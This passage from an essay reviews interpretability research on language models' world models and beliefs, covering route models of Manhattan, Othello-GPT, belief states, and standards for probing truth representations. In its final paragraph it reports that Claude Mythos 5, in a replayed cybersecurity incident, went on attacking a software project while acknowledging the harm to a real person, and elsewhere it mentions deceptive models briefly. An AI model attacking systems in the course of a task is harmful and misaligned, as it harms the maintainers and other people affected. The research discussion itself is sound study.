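The models did very well by the usual standards. The one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between two new points 97% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each.

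Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They put every intersection in its true place and added false streets only when a route forced them to. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So the model's mistakes were not just random errors on top of a correct map.

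The difference mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Those trained on efficient routes soon failed to reach their destinations, while the random-walk model coped much better. The description "it knows its way around Manhattan" had compressed a large number of ordinary routes and would have passed Dennett's test on them, but it didn't predict what would happen after a detour. The probes didn't reveal this because they showed only that the model encoded its location, not that it encoded how the streets connect.

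Othello-GPT did better when it was trained on random games. That version passed Vafa and colleagues' test and kept playing almost perfectly when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 games from human championships, failed the test and broke down immediately when its moves were replaced. Random games and random walks include many odd situations that experts and taxi drivers avoid, which may be why networks trained on them learned more about the board and the streets.

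GPT-4, a larger model, has the same problem. It solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible often differed between the two sets.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also tests what a model has learned, by training it further on a small amount of data and looking at how it extrapolates to new situations. If a model of planetary orbits has learned Newton's mechanics, for example, it should extrapolate towards Newton's forces. Models that did better on such tests also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying world.

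### Probabilities over hidden states

Othello moves depend on a board that the list of moves doesn't show. Most text similarly depends on things it doesn't state, and predicting it well can require tracking them.

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle forever. Anna starts reading at an unknown point and sees 1, then 0. She has read either the fixed 1 and a random 0, in which case the fixed 0 comes next, or a random 1 and the fixed 0, in which case the fixed 1 comes next. These cases are equally likely, so she gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each for the next digit.

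Ben has seen 1, 1, 0, 1. Two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, so he knows where the machine is in its cycle. The next digit is random, so he too gives each digit a probability of one half.

Suppose the machine prints a 0 for both of them. Anna can conclude that it was the fixed 0, so a 1 must follow. Ben knows that it was the random digit, so a 0 must follow. They had given the same odds for that digit but must now make opposite predictions for the one after it. Remembering those odds is therefore not enough to keep predicting well. A reader needs either to reread all the digits or to track how likely the machine is to be at each point in its cycle. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

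Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on the output of simple machines with hidden states, then looked for belief states inside the networks. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the networks encode the correct probabilities for the hidden states in a form that a simple probe can read. For a machine with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state, and the points form a fractal.

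Training only to predict the next token led the networks to keep track of something the tokens don't show. So belief-like states can be how a network makes its statistical predictions, and the two explanations need not conflict.

But a belief state in this sense is about whatever produced the text, usually a writer, and isn't yet a belief about the world. A network might give a high probability to "this writer thinks Balzac married in Paris" without representing anything about where Balzac did marry. Likewise, Gemini could have encoded that a passage about 2026 was probably satire, which is a view about the passage, not the date. Sometimes the two kinds of belief coincide, as in Othello, where the hidden state behind the moves is the board. Shai and colleagues could also check their networks against a known list of hidden states, but nobody has such a list for English.

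### Four conditions for a belief representation

Researchers look for a model's beliefs about the world by looking inside it for something that marks statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions that such a representation should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree. They accept that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation, but they look inside models partly because they think behaviour is poor evidence. For example, a model can't collect its winnings from a bet, so there may be little point in offering it one. That reason looks weaker now, since Smolin and Wilder could predict how models bet for imaginary points from the models' statements in other conversations.

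**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, and the probes scored over 80% on common facts. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added statements containing "not", even after training the probes on some other negated statements. The probes must have been detecting a property that merely correlated with truth in the original data. Many properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

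**Coherence.** If the representation marks a statement as true, it should mark any rewording as true and the negation as false. Experimenters can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the representation should mark exactly one of the two as true. Burns and colleagues used coherence to train probes without labeling any statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many other properties are coherent in the same way, such as being believed by most people in the West. They add that these probes failed on some negated sentences.

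**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and medicine. This is close to Millhouse's requirement of a short key. A uniform method also lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. The evidence was discouraging at first. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in the space of the network's internal numbers could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

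Friedman and Duede (2026) describe later results as more encouraging in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Marks and Tegmark found a clear structure in sufficiently large models that carried over from one set of statements to another. Bürger and colleagues identified two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is negated. This would explain the earlier failures, because a probe trained only on positive statements cannot separate the two directions.

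The model should **use** the representation as a believer would. Marks and Tegmark changed the internal numbers that seemed to encode truth, and this changed how likely a model was to label a statement "True" or "False". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper.

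Evidence about use is the hardest to interpret, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two produce different statements. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence on this condition unclear.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does well on accuracy and use, but it covers only one very small domain. Probes now provide reasonable evidence that large models encode something close to truth for ordinary statements, but much less evidence that the models rely on it when giving advice or carrying out a task.

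### Several mechanisms for one answer

Even when researchers find the right sort of representation, it may be only one of several things that determine an answer. Beckmann and Queloz think this is normal for language models. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, others compute its final digit, and together they produce 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, including football. The name separately makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives.

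It is hard to say which of these mechanisms is the belief that Jordan plays basketball, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks each belief must be a single inner item. Dennett requires only that the description of the behaviour be short, and "it believes that Jordan plays basketball" is short however many mechanisms are involved. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about understanding. They argue that people look for simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once. A language model can use that many, so Beckmann and Queloz don't think a messy mechanism rules out understanding.

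Predicting a model's behaviour from its internals is riskier when it uses a mix of mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms that found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's logical form but is overridden by others that respond to whether the content is plausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. Someone who had found only the logical mechanism would have expected the model to accept both, so finding a mechanism isn't enough to know when the model will rely on it. The failure doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about logic, since people are also more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion sounds right.

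### Why probes need behavioural evidence

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't establish what a model believes without much more evidence from behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole trial on that basis without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of what a model merely accepts could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

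Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer would stop treating her client as innocent if he asked to look after her children. An experimenter could test whether a model believes or only accepts that a file has a backup by varying the evidence for the backup and, separately, how much losing the file would matter. This distinction is worth taking seriously because Gemini tends to play along with scenarios it treats as hypothetical.

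Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In Othello-GPT, for example, simple probes for black and white did badly, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect. They would keep internal methods but combine them with tests of behaviour in many different settings. I think they are right that a probe's label needs this support. A probe trained on facts about capital cities might detect truth, acceptance or what an encyclopaedia would contain, and we can tell which it detects only by testing cases where these differ.

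Once researchers have tested a probe in this way, they could use it to answer questions that behaviour leaves open. In the replay of the cybersecurity incident, Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking a software project even though, when asked separately, it said that an attack would harm a real person. Suppose a well-tested probe could detect whether the model represented the project's maintainer as real. If the model did so throughout the attack, it probably had the belief and gave it little weight. If the model did so only after someone asked, the belief was probably not available to guide the attack, and a forecaster could expect that asking in time would change what the model did.
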